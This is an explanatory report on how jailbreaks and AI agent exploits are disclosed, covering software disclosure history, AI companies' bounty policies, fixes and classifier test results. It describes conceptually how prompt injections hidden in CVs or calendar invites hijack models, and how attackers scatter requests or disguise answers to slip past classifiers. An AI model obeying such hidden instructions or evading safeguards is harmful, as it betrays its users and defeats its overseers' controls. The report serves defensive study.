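# Disclosing jailbreaks and AI agent exploits: reports, fixes and publication

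## Jailbreaks, agent exploits and the ways flaws are disclosed

Companies that run AI models build in safeguards intended to stop the models from giving harmful help, and outsiders keep finding ways past them. Someone who finds a bypass can stay silent, tell the company, tell other parties in confidence (such as a government or a second company whose model has the same weakness), or publish. People who find software flaws have faced this choice for decades. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the affected company privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Applied to AI, this becomes a norm that a bypass should be released with a fix rather than as a working attack alone.

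The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is an American organisation that passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned. In its *Why We Wrote This Guide*, the finder of a flaw keeps asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell. People who find flaws in AI systems have few good options. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes two main ways to disclose a jailbreak: submit it to a company's bounty programme under a confidentiality agreement with no end date, or post it on X, as many finders do. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks as an outsider, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

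### Safeguards and the attacks on them

Developers combine several safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests, and unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check requests or answers and block those they classify as harmful. A company may also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns of use. A classifier can block a request that gets past the model's training, so a technique that works on the model alone may fail against the finished product. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that such safeguards "aren't foolproof".

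A jailbreak is a way for a model's own user, acting as the attacker, to prompt it into producing output its safeguards should block. A harmless example is a pupil who wraps a question in a story to get the answer from a tutoring assistant instructed to give only hints. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, could still get past the safeguards of every system it tried, but its testers now needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, rather than minutes as before, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

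In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the model acts on them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. This works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and nothing in that process separates commands from data.

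An agent exploit is an attack that makes an AI system with tools or permissions take a harmful action or leak data. Suppose an assistant can edit its user's calendar, and a stranger's invitation contains hidden text that makes it reschedule every meeting. The hidden text is a prompt injection, but the damage happens outside the chat. According to David C, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. An attacker with access to a calendar is a nuisance, but one with access to a company's mailbox or database could do much more harm.

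Who should be told about a flaw depends partly on who it puts at risk. Prompt injections often put the product's own users at risk, and those users can disconnect a tool once they learn of the flaw. Jailbreaks can endanger people who have never used the model and who could do little in response to a public warning.

### How software disclosure developed

Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* traces the argument over publishing weaknesses to an 1853 treatise on locks. In early computing, users who found a flaw customarily told only the vendor, the company behind the product. In 1988 a Cornell student, Robert Morris, released a worm (a program that spreads itself from machine to machine) that infected several thousand computers. CERT/CC was founded in response that same year, according to Palella's *Vulnerability Disclosure, The Double Edged Sword*.

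CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the vendors, and published the details once a fix existed. Finders gave up publicity, and vendors promised nothing definite in return. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, an essay from November 2001, the security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT/CC would not publish before there was a fix, and that many flaws stayed open for years. He added that some vendors threatened researchers who spoke up.

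Full disclosure, the practice of publishing a flaw's details at once whether or not a fix exists, grew out of that frustration. The mailing list Bugtraq opened in 1993 because CERT/CC was handling the job badly, according to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*. Vendors often dismissed reported flaws as "theoretical", and Goerzen and Coleman's *Hacking Security* describes how hackers responded by releasing tools. L0pht released one that recovered passwords from Windows systems, and the Cult of the Dead Cow released one that let even non-technical people control a Windows machine remotely, with or without its owner's consent. Finders who published this way accepted that criminals would read the details too, but vendors could no longer ignore the flaw, and the people running the affected machines heard about it as early as anyone else.

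In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a new policy of publishing every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. Active attacks or an especially serious threat could move the date earlier or later. Hernan (2000) announced the policy on Bugtraq in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made the vendors' case against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws. Five worms had just done billions of dollars of damage. Culp (2001) wrote in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that all five used flaws for which someone had published such instructions, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. He argued that administrators did not need the instructions because they could install a patch without knowing how the attack worked.

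The link between the publications and the worms is hard to dispute. But Culp also reported that vendors had shipped the patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year earlier. Delaying publication until a patch was ready would not have protected the victims, because they had not installed the patches they already had available.

Schneier replied by proposing a graph of the danger from a flaw over time, which is still a useful way to frame the problem. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps by orders of magnitude when somebody writes a tool that anyone can run, and falls, though never to zero, once a patch comes out. Everybody wants to shrink the area under that curve. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the curve low by limiting who knows about the flaw, while advocates of publication try to make it short by forcing a quick fix. Schneier judged that publication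 had helped "much more than it hurts", based on how vendors' behaviour had changed and without a count of attacks on either side.

The two men disagreed less than their titles suggest. Schneier also thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools, and wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice. But he still defended demonstration code, because vendors denied flaws until they saw one work and nobody could check a patch without it. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when they are hard to fix and their abuse would cause serious harm. Some jailbreaks plausibly belong in that class.

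By 2010 the common practice was called "responsible disclosure". Vendors called finders irresponsible for publishing before there was a patch, and finders said the same of vendors who were slow to release one. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) proposed "coordinated" as a more neutral word, though the company conceded in Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges* that the change was mainly one of name. The new name did not settle who sets the publication date. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* allows a reporter to publish at the end of the proposed period if the vendor disagrees or does not answer. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, understood coordinated disclosure to mean that the vendor always decides.

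Project Zero's researchers had followed vendors' timetables for more than a decade before they abandoned the practice. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). The team now gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in time, the team publishes the details 30 days later. Otherwise, it publishes them at the deadline, which it can extend by up to 14 days if a fix is nearly ready.

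By July 2025, Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch, so it reports that 95.5% were fixed under deadline. That figure includes fixes made during the grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws since the grace period was introduced in 2015, vendors fixed about 85% within 90 days. The team acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of those with no deadline. Part of its success may therefore come at the expense of other people's reports.

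The deadline is still in force. Google Project Zero's public list of pending reports, *Reporting Transparency*, includes flaws that the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with a deadline of 28 January 2027. The list began as a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product and the dates but withholds the technical details (Willis, 2025).

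Bug bounties are programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports. According to Fisher, in *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, Netscape offered cash and merchandise for bugs in a test version of its browser in 1995, but the idea took off only nine years later with Mozilla's programme. Walshe and Simpson (2022), in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure programme effectiveness*, distinguish bounties from disclosure programmes, which publish a reporting channel and rules but promise no payment. Either kind may include a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The company gets reports on terms it sets, and the finder gets a chance of payment and perhaps some legal protection. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, call this piecework and say that the conditions for payment vary greatly between companies.

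A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a public reference number for one flaw. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10.

### The norm and its three readings

The pairing of flaw and remedy is part of the standard definition. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as disclosing flaws "and their mitigations". (A fix removes a flaw; a mitigation only makes it harder to use.) Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* applies the idea to AI and proposes that developers tell each other about significant risks and "corresponding mitigations". In its general form, the norm is that people should report a bypass together with a fix and should not release it as a standalone working attack. "Together with a fix" can mean three different things:

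1. The reporter proposes a fix. Whoever reports the bypass also suggests how to close it.
2. Publication waits for the company's fix. The reporter need only describe the bypass, but stays quiet in public until the company has changed its system.
3. A published attack comes with a defence. Whoever publishes also gives readers something they can use against the attack.

Researchers can easily satisfy one of these and break another. A researcher might report a jailbreak and wait for the company to act before posting the details, but never propose a fix. A university group might publish an attack together with a matching defence, without warning anyone first or waiting for a fix.

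Software practice supports the three unequally, and treats proposing a fix as a courtesy. The example report form in NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* has room for "any mitigations or recommendations", but the sample policy in the same document lists only the flaw's location, type and steps to reproduce it. Google Project Zero often suggests a patch, and has the staff to write one. An outsider probing a commercial chatbot cannot see its training or its classifiers, and could offer little more than a guess. Anthropic's statement is about exchanges between developers, who can each alter their own models, so it gives little support for asking a lone finder to propose a fix.

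The core of coordinated disclosure is waiting for the company to fix a flaw before publishing it, though CERT/CC has limited the wait since 2000. Culp wanted announcements to tell users which products are affected, how bad the damage could be and how to protect themselves, but to leave out the attack instructions entirely.

### Where AI models strain the software model

Opinions differ on whether AI needs its own disclosure rules. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* for a separate process, because machine-learning models pose problems that the software process was not built for. A coalition of university researchers took a different approach in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC's existing system. One person involved says in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI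 platforms* that AI researchers are only starting to learn which security processes they could "adopt or adapt". Three features of AI models make these processes difficult to adapt.

Jailbreaks can be hard to reproduce because a model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The usual way to start checking a software report is to follow the finder's instructions and see whether the flaw appears, but a single failed attempt at a jailbreak proves very little. A useful report has to include how often the technique works and over how many tries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in *Securing AI* that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle, with high failure rates, and are more useful as warnings than as weapons. That report mainly considered systems such as image recognition, where poor lighting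 can spoil an attack. It is weak evidence about chatbots, because an attacker can try again.

A jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on a competitor's, whereas a software flaw is normally in one company's code or in a component with known users. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". In an extreme case, CERT/CC had already published a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, can be fooled by deliberately altered inputs. Nobody knew whom to notify, because the method's inventors run none of the affected systems and there was no list of the companies that do. In September 2025, Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI left open the question of how to handle attacks that transfer between models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public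 Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

An AI company that hosts its own model can distribute a fix more easily than the vendors of 2001 could, because it can change the model for every user at once and nobody has to install anything. How well the fix works is less certain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. CSET expected repairs to fix flaws only partly and to cost money or reduce performance, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection. If a company can only make an attack harder, a finder who has agreed to wait for the fix has no obvious date to stop waiting.

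## Which flaws AI companies accept reports about

Someone who finds a flaw can wait for a fix only if the company accepts the report. The large AI companies readily accept reports of attacks that steal data or take over accounts, but most of them exclude jailbreaks from their main bounty programmes. This difference comes from how software security defines a reportable problem.

### Vulnerabilities and flaws

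The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. An attack harms confidentiality if it exposes private data to outsiders, integrity if it changes data or a system's behaviour without permission, and availability if it stops the system from working.

Most agent exploits fit this definition. For example, an assistant that forwards its user's mail to an attacker has failed to keep the mail confidential. Jailbreaks fit less well, because someone who gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen hasn't read anyone's data, altered anyone's files or interrupted the service. Companies mostly don't classify the lost refusal as a failure of integrity in their rules, although one could. The definition also leaves out bias, such as a model working worse for one group than for another.

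Cattell and colleagues therefore propose a broader term, "flaw", for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope sets the limits of its intended operation, including known problems. Developers would state both in an extended model card, the document that describes a model to its users. In one example from the paper, a developer promises in the card that an image generator's pictures will be safe for children and free of demographic bias. If the generator drew nearly all doctors as men, a user could report a flaw, even though nobody had attacked the system or stolen data.

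A single mistake would rarely qualify, because everyone expects models to make some. Telling a spam filter's maker about one missed email is of little use, but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. Reporters would submit sample inputs and outputs, and the company could reject a report if the samples were statistically biased. An independent panel would hear appeals and could examine the company's confidential data.

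This broader notion also has a gap, because the developer writes the card. Cattell and colleagues say that the main purpose of the scope is to exclude known issues that the company cannot or will not resolve within a year. One of their sample statements describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injections do not count as flaws. A developer could therefore reduce what counts as a flaw by promising less. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause that would extend the card to any use whose popularity passes a set threshold. That would help with, for example, a general chatbot that many people consult about their health. It would do little about dangerous jailbreaks, because few people ask a model for help with a weapon.

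### What 264 companies accept

The best evidence on companies' rules comes from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025). They took 264 AI companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). Of the other 168, most run a bug bounty, some run an unpaid disclosure programme, and 21 offer little more than a contact address.

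Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers split the AI passages in those policies into 422 units and assigned each a theme. Two of them independently coded a random sample of 100 units, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and one of them then coded the rest. They also used archived pages to trace 205 policy changes from 2018 onwards. The data end in August 2025.

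The researchers counted how often the policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. These are some of their counts:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Breach of authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

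Companies accept a report when the policy describes the flaw by the security property it breaks, and often refuse when the policy describes it by what the model says. This pattern is clear enough despite the small numbers, but three acceptances out of eleven are weak evidence about the hundreds of companies that never mention jailbreaks. The categories also overlap, since a prompt injection may be used to get someone's data.

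Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. The 46 companies they call proactive clarify how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain their rules in some detail. Another 29, such as Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or types of flaw to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI at the time, send AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing.

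The 115 silent companies have a channel for reporting flaws but no rules of their own on AI. They do not always refuse reports about AI flaws, however. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through a prompt injection, even though its policy did not mention AI flaws.

The remaining 103 companies are labelled restrictive, which is slightly misleading because only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all, and many may be young firms that have not yet set one up.

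The researchers also compared the policies with 320 incidents up to December 2024 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Model theft and deliberately altered inputs, which several large companies cover at length in their policies, each made up less than a tenth of the incidents.

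This mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks. The database relies on press coverage and public submissions, so it will miss a data leak that a company quietly fixed. Many of the incidents also involved no bypass, such as a chatbot giving a false answer to an honest question, and a better channel for reporting jailbreaks would not have prevented those. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track harmful content, but do not ask them to include it in their bounties.

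### The reasons for refusing

Companies most often excluded AI flaws that had no demonstrable impact (eight companies) or were expected behaviour (seven). Five excluded flaws that were hard to reproduce, four excluded low-risk flaws, and two excluded flaws that could not be patched.

Google gives three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of its AI bug bounty program, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). One is that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. But the user can later harm other people with what the model produced. The security company Mindgard found a jailbreak that made xAI's model Grok create sexual and violent images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). Mindgard's founder said the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of a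 real person.

Some versions of the argument are circular. Asana, which makes project-management software, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". Hardly any jailbreak can have a security impact if the term covers only harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

Piao and colleagues offer a better defence of the companies by comparing a model to a spell-checker, whose maker nobody expects to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter. The comparison is sound for output that people could easily get elsewhere, and the companies draw a similar line. The March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, for example, excludes harmful answers that are already available online. The comparison fails when the model supplies something its user could not otherwise have found or understood, which is the situation that safeguards against helping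 with biological weapons are meant for.

The people who check reports can struggle to reproduce attacks. Brown and Jaycox say that even a well-written report with a clear video may not be enough. When an attempt fails, Google's staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. If it does work once in a hundred, someone who tries it ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only refusals, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. An attacker can automate 300 tries, though account monitoring might catch them.

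A jailbreak can work even when attempts to reproduce it fail. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tested Mindgard's prompt, but a video showed the technique still working for researchers that weekend, and Mindgard said that repeated attempts could eventually succeed. A checker who got the same results as Axios might have closed the report.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty (2026) accepts attacks that hijack another person's agent only if they work at least 50% of the time. Such an attack will almost always work at least once in five tries, although confirming the rate takes more attempts. The threshold makes reports quicker to check, but it is a poor measure of harm. An injection that works one time in ten would not qualify, but if an attacker sent it to 1,000 people and every recipient's assistant read it, the attacker could expect to hijack about 100 assistants.

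Microsoft asks people who report flaws through its *Copilot Bounty Program* for the conversation's ID, so that staff don't have to rely only on reproducing the flaw.

Companies have reason to want reports they can check quickly. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports across all its products in 2024 and paid for nearly 600 (Meta, *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024*, 2025). By October 2026, Google had stopped taking product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme because reviewers could not keep up with invalid AI-generated ones (Markovic, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). A broad invitation to report jailbreaks could also bring in more invalid reports than reviewers can handle.

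Calling a behaviour "expected" confuses what a company predicts with what it accepts. The travel site Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models", which is reasonable for an occasional wandering answer. But a developer that trains its model to refuse and adds classifiers to block harmful output does not accept that output, even if it predicts that somebody will get past these defences. Rejecting a report because the behaviour is expected is easier to justify when the user chose the risk. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking each time, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible.

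Finally, companies say they cannot fix jailbreaks. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 bounty rules that model safety issues were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Brown and Jaycox add that the number of possible jailbreaks may be infinite, and that duplicate reports are hard to identify in a programme that pays only the first reporter.

This may all be true, but it does not explain why companies accept reports about some flaws and not others. David C of the NCSC argues that prompt injection may be just as hard to eliminate, yet the policies that Piao and colleagues studied accepted it in 10 of 14 mentions. Companies more plausibly accept these reports because a prompt injection can hurt their own customers. Brown and Jaycox also conceded that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and said that Google would give some researchers grants to study them.

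### Changes since August 2025

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that are not security vulnerabilities. It covers hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways of evading account bans. The agents include its Atlas browser and its coding tool Codex, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. So OpenAI now pays for reports of some AI flaws that it used to direct to a form.

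OpenAI continues to exclude jailbreaks, except in private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It may also reward an unlisted flaw if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Few jailbreaks could qualify under that exception if OpenAI still believes what it wrote in 2024. Its next change, in November 2026, was a large increase in rewards for vulnerabilities in its software (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

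Anthropic has separate channels for the two kinds of problem. A May 2026 version of its security bounty covers infrastructure and code, while jailbreaks, harmful content and similar concerns are supposed to be emailed to a different address. A second bounty, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays for universal jailbreaks that get past Anthropic's classifiers and extract detailed information about biological threats. Participants must apply, be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement. People outside that programme can submit such jailbreaks through a form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page.

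This arrangement also addresses some of Google's objections. Anthropic gives participants a fixed set of harmful questions and grades how detailed and accurate the answers are, so it can compare jailbreaks without collecting every possible one. Such a bounty was already unusual in July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed none at DeepSeek and noted that Google excluded jailbreaks and Meta limited its programme to privacy and security.

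Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that it covers flaws in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral. Attacks that alter a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model qualify. Google still excludes jailbreaks, ten months after Brown and Jaycox said it was reconsidering. It wants users to report them through each product's feedback tools, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. SecurityWeek also lists prompt injections as excluded, but one that leaked a victim's data would presumably qualify because of the leak.

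Microsoft takes both kinds of report through one portal, where people can label a content problem "AI derived harm", but its Copilot bounty program normally doesn't pay for reports of content problems. Meta wants reports of privacy or security issues in its language models, such as ways to extract training data. xAI directs reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections to its safety team, and reports of security flaws to its bounty program. Its published instructions had an expiry date of June 2026.

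### Four cases at the boundary

Rude output is the easiest case. OpenAI gives it as an example of what it does not want reported, and Microsoft lists offensive language among content issues, which it does not rate for severity. A user who tricks a chatbot into swearing is normally the only person who sees the result, and can close the window. Under the broader notion of a flaw, whether rude output counts would depend on what the developer had promised. If a tutoring assistant advertised as safe for children swore repeatedly, that would be worth reporting even if nobody had attacked it.

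Companies differ on whether to accept reports of leaked system prompts. The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's conversation starts, and developers often want to keep it private. Microsoft does not consider its extraction a vulnerability. 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla that covers many companies' models, marks prompt extraction as not applicable for most of the models it lists. Google's March 2025 rules accepted it only if the prompt contained sensitive information. That seems the most sensible test, because leaking an instruction to be polite harms nobody. Leaking a password could cause harm, although developers should not put passwords in system prompts.

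A universal biology jailbreak could do the most harm of the four, and companies differ most on how they handle it. Anthropic has a bounty and a public form for it. OpenAI runs private campaigns, but only occasionally. Google takes reports of it through the same feedback tool as complaints about rude answers. Microsoft includes biological weapons among its content categories if the information is not readily available to the public, again without a severity rating. A test based on whose session the attack affects would put this jailbreak in the same class as one that makes a model swear, which is a good reason to reject that test for severe harms.

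Anthropic's rule also has a weakness, because it excludes narrow jailbreaks that yield a single answer from the bounty, and someone who already has most of the necessary knowledge might need only one answer.

Nearly every company wants reports of agents that leak another person's email. Microsoft rates such an attack Critical if the victim does not have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click. 0DIN's *Program Scope* distinguishes attacks that make an application read, write or execute something without authorisation from those that affect only a model's output, which it treats as jailbreaks. Companies may still exclude some reports of agent attacks. OpenAI excludes attacks that work less than half the time. Anthropic is already working on a broad fix for ways around Claude Code's permission prompt, and warns that it will probably close new reports of them as duplicates.

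Whether a company will accept a report is less clear when it did not build the agent. In early 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty for invited researchers that excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. If such an agent leaks email, the person who finds the flaw may have to contact the agent's builder, who may be an individual or a small firm with no reporting channel.

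## What counts as a fix and what it means to report with one

Once a company accepts a report of a jailbreak, it can retrain the model to refuse, train a classifier to detect the attack, ban the accounts that use it, limit who may use the model, or withdraw the model. Only withdrawal is certain to stop the jailbreak, and it also stops all legitimate use. The other responses are mitigations, so anyone who wants jailbreak reports to include a fix has to decide how effective a mitigation must be to count as one.

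### What a company can change

A developer retrains refusals by adding the attack to the examples that teach the model what to decline. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that updates both its model and its classifiers every 24 hours, using jailbreaks from its bounty programme, its own logs and the internet. A daily cycle looks optimistic, because a real developer would also have to check each time that the model had not got worse at other things.

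Refusal training does not seem to do much against determined attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a sample of prompts that testers had written to get past Anthropic's safeguards against several versions of a model. About 16% succeeded against a version without safety training, and about 14% against a version with it. With classifiers checking both requests and answers, 0.5% succeeded. The 16% is probably low because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily that even an unguarded model often gave nothing harmful. The test covered refusal training in general, and retraining against a particular jailbreak might work better against that jailbreak.

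A classifier is easier to change, because the developer can replace it without touching the model. How many requests it refuses depends on how broadly the developer draws the boundary. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, almost all biology questions were sent to a weaker model instead. A finer boundary would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests going to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their research.

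According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the safeguards on Fable 5 also kept several independent organisations from fully evaluating it, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the weaker model.

Banning an account can be automatic and almost immediate, but it stops only one user and leaves the technique working for everyone else. The imagined developer in the safety case suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and checks identities to make opening another one difficult. Mistaken bans would fall mostly on people whose honest work resembles misuse. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' wrongful refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so a chemist would probably receive warnings sooner than a novelist.

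A company can also give access only to people it has checked. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals models with looser biology safeguards. They avoid many refusals this way, but they have to apply, and a student or amateur with a good reason to ask may not qualify. Clymer and colleagues reserve restricted access for extreme cases.

A developer can withdraw a model the same day. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day of a US government order in June 2026 and restored it 19 days later with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

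### Blocking a whole class from one example

If a new classifier blocked only the exact prompt in a report, an attacker could get around it by changing a few words. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), a group that included Anthropic researchers, tested in *Rapid Response* whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. They used six known strategies, such as putting the request into a cipher or gradually steering a conversation towards a forbidden subject, and showed the defender one successful example of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers used these and harmless prompts to retrain a classifier that reads incoming requests.

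Averaged over three models, this cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. For altered versions that the defender had not seen, such as those using a different cipher, the success rate fell by 93.6%. Across both kinds of attack, about 12% succeeded when the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, compared with about 1.3% when they added all the imitations.

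They also had a model write text-matching rules, which are probably the closest thing to an emergency patch. With only one example per strategy, the rules cut repeat attacks more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on the altered versions.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The increase may be larger on other prompts, because the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection of conversations. A bigger concern is that the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, while a real attacker will look for attacks the new classifier misses. Peng and colleagues accept that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design around it.

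Rapid response also depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak in time. The researchers suggest disclosure and bug bounties as ways to find out sooner. They warn that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can cause great damage. It suits harms that take many exchanges with the model, because the developer can step in before the attacker has finished.

### Classifier results in 2025 and 2026

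Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a model generates from written rules about what to allow and block. In the first large test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten, even when an answer needed only half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a commercial product.

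Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. On 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic next invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The safeguards were beaten within a week, which is not long even though the attackers had some help that criminals would lack. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in normal operation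 it could have investigated repeat offenders and updated the classifiers.

Later testing found two general weaknesses. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that read the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with a classifier that reads the two together. To save money, they then added a first check that needs less computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. In the final version, this check uses the model's internal activity and passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

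They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
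| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is large, and a refusal rate of one request in 2,000 is low, particularly as some of those refusals will have been correct. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and even if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed.

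No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is better evidence than the bounty results of what a well-resourced attacker could do.

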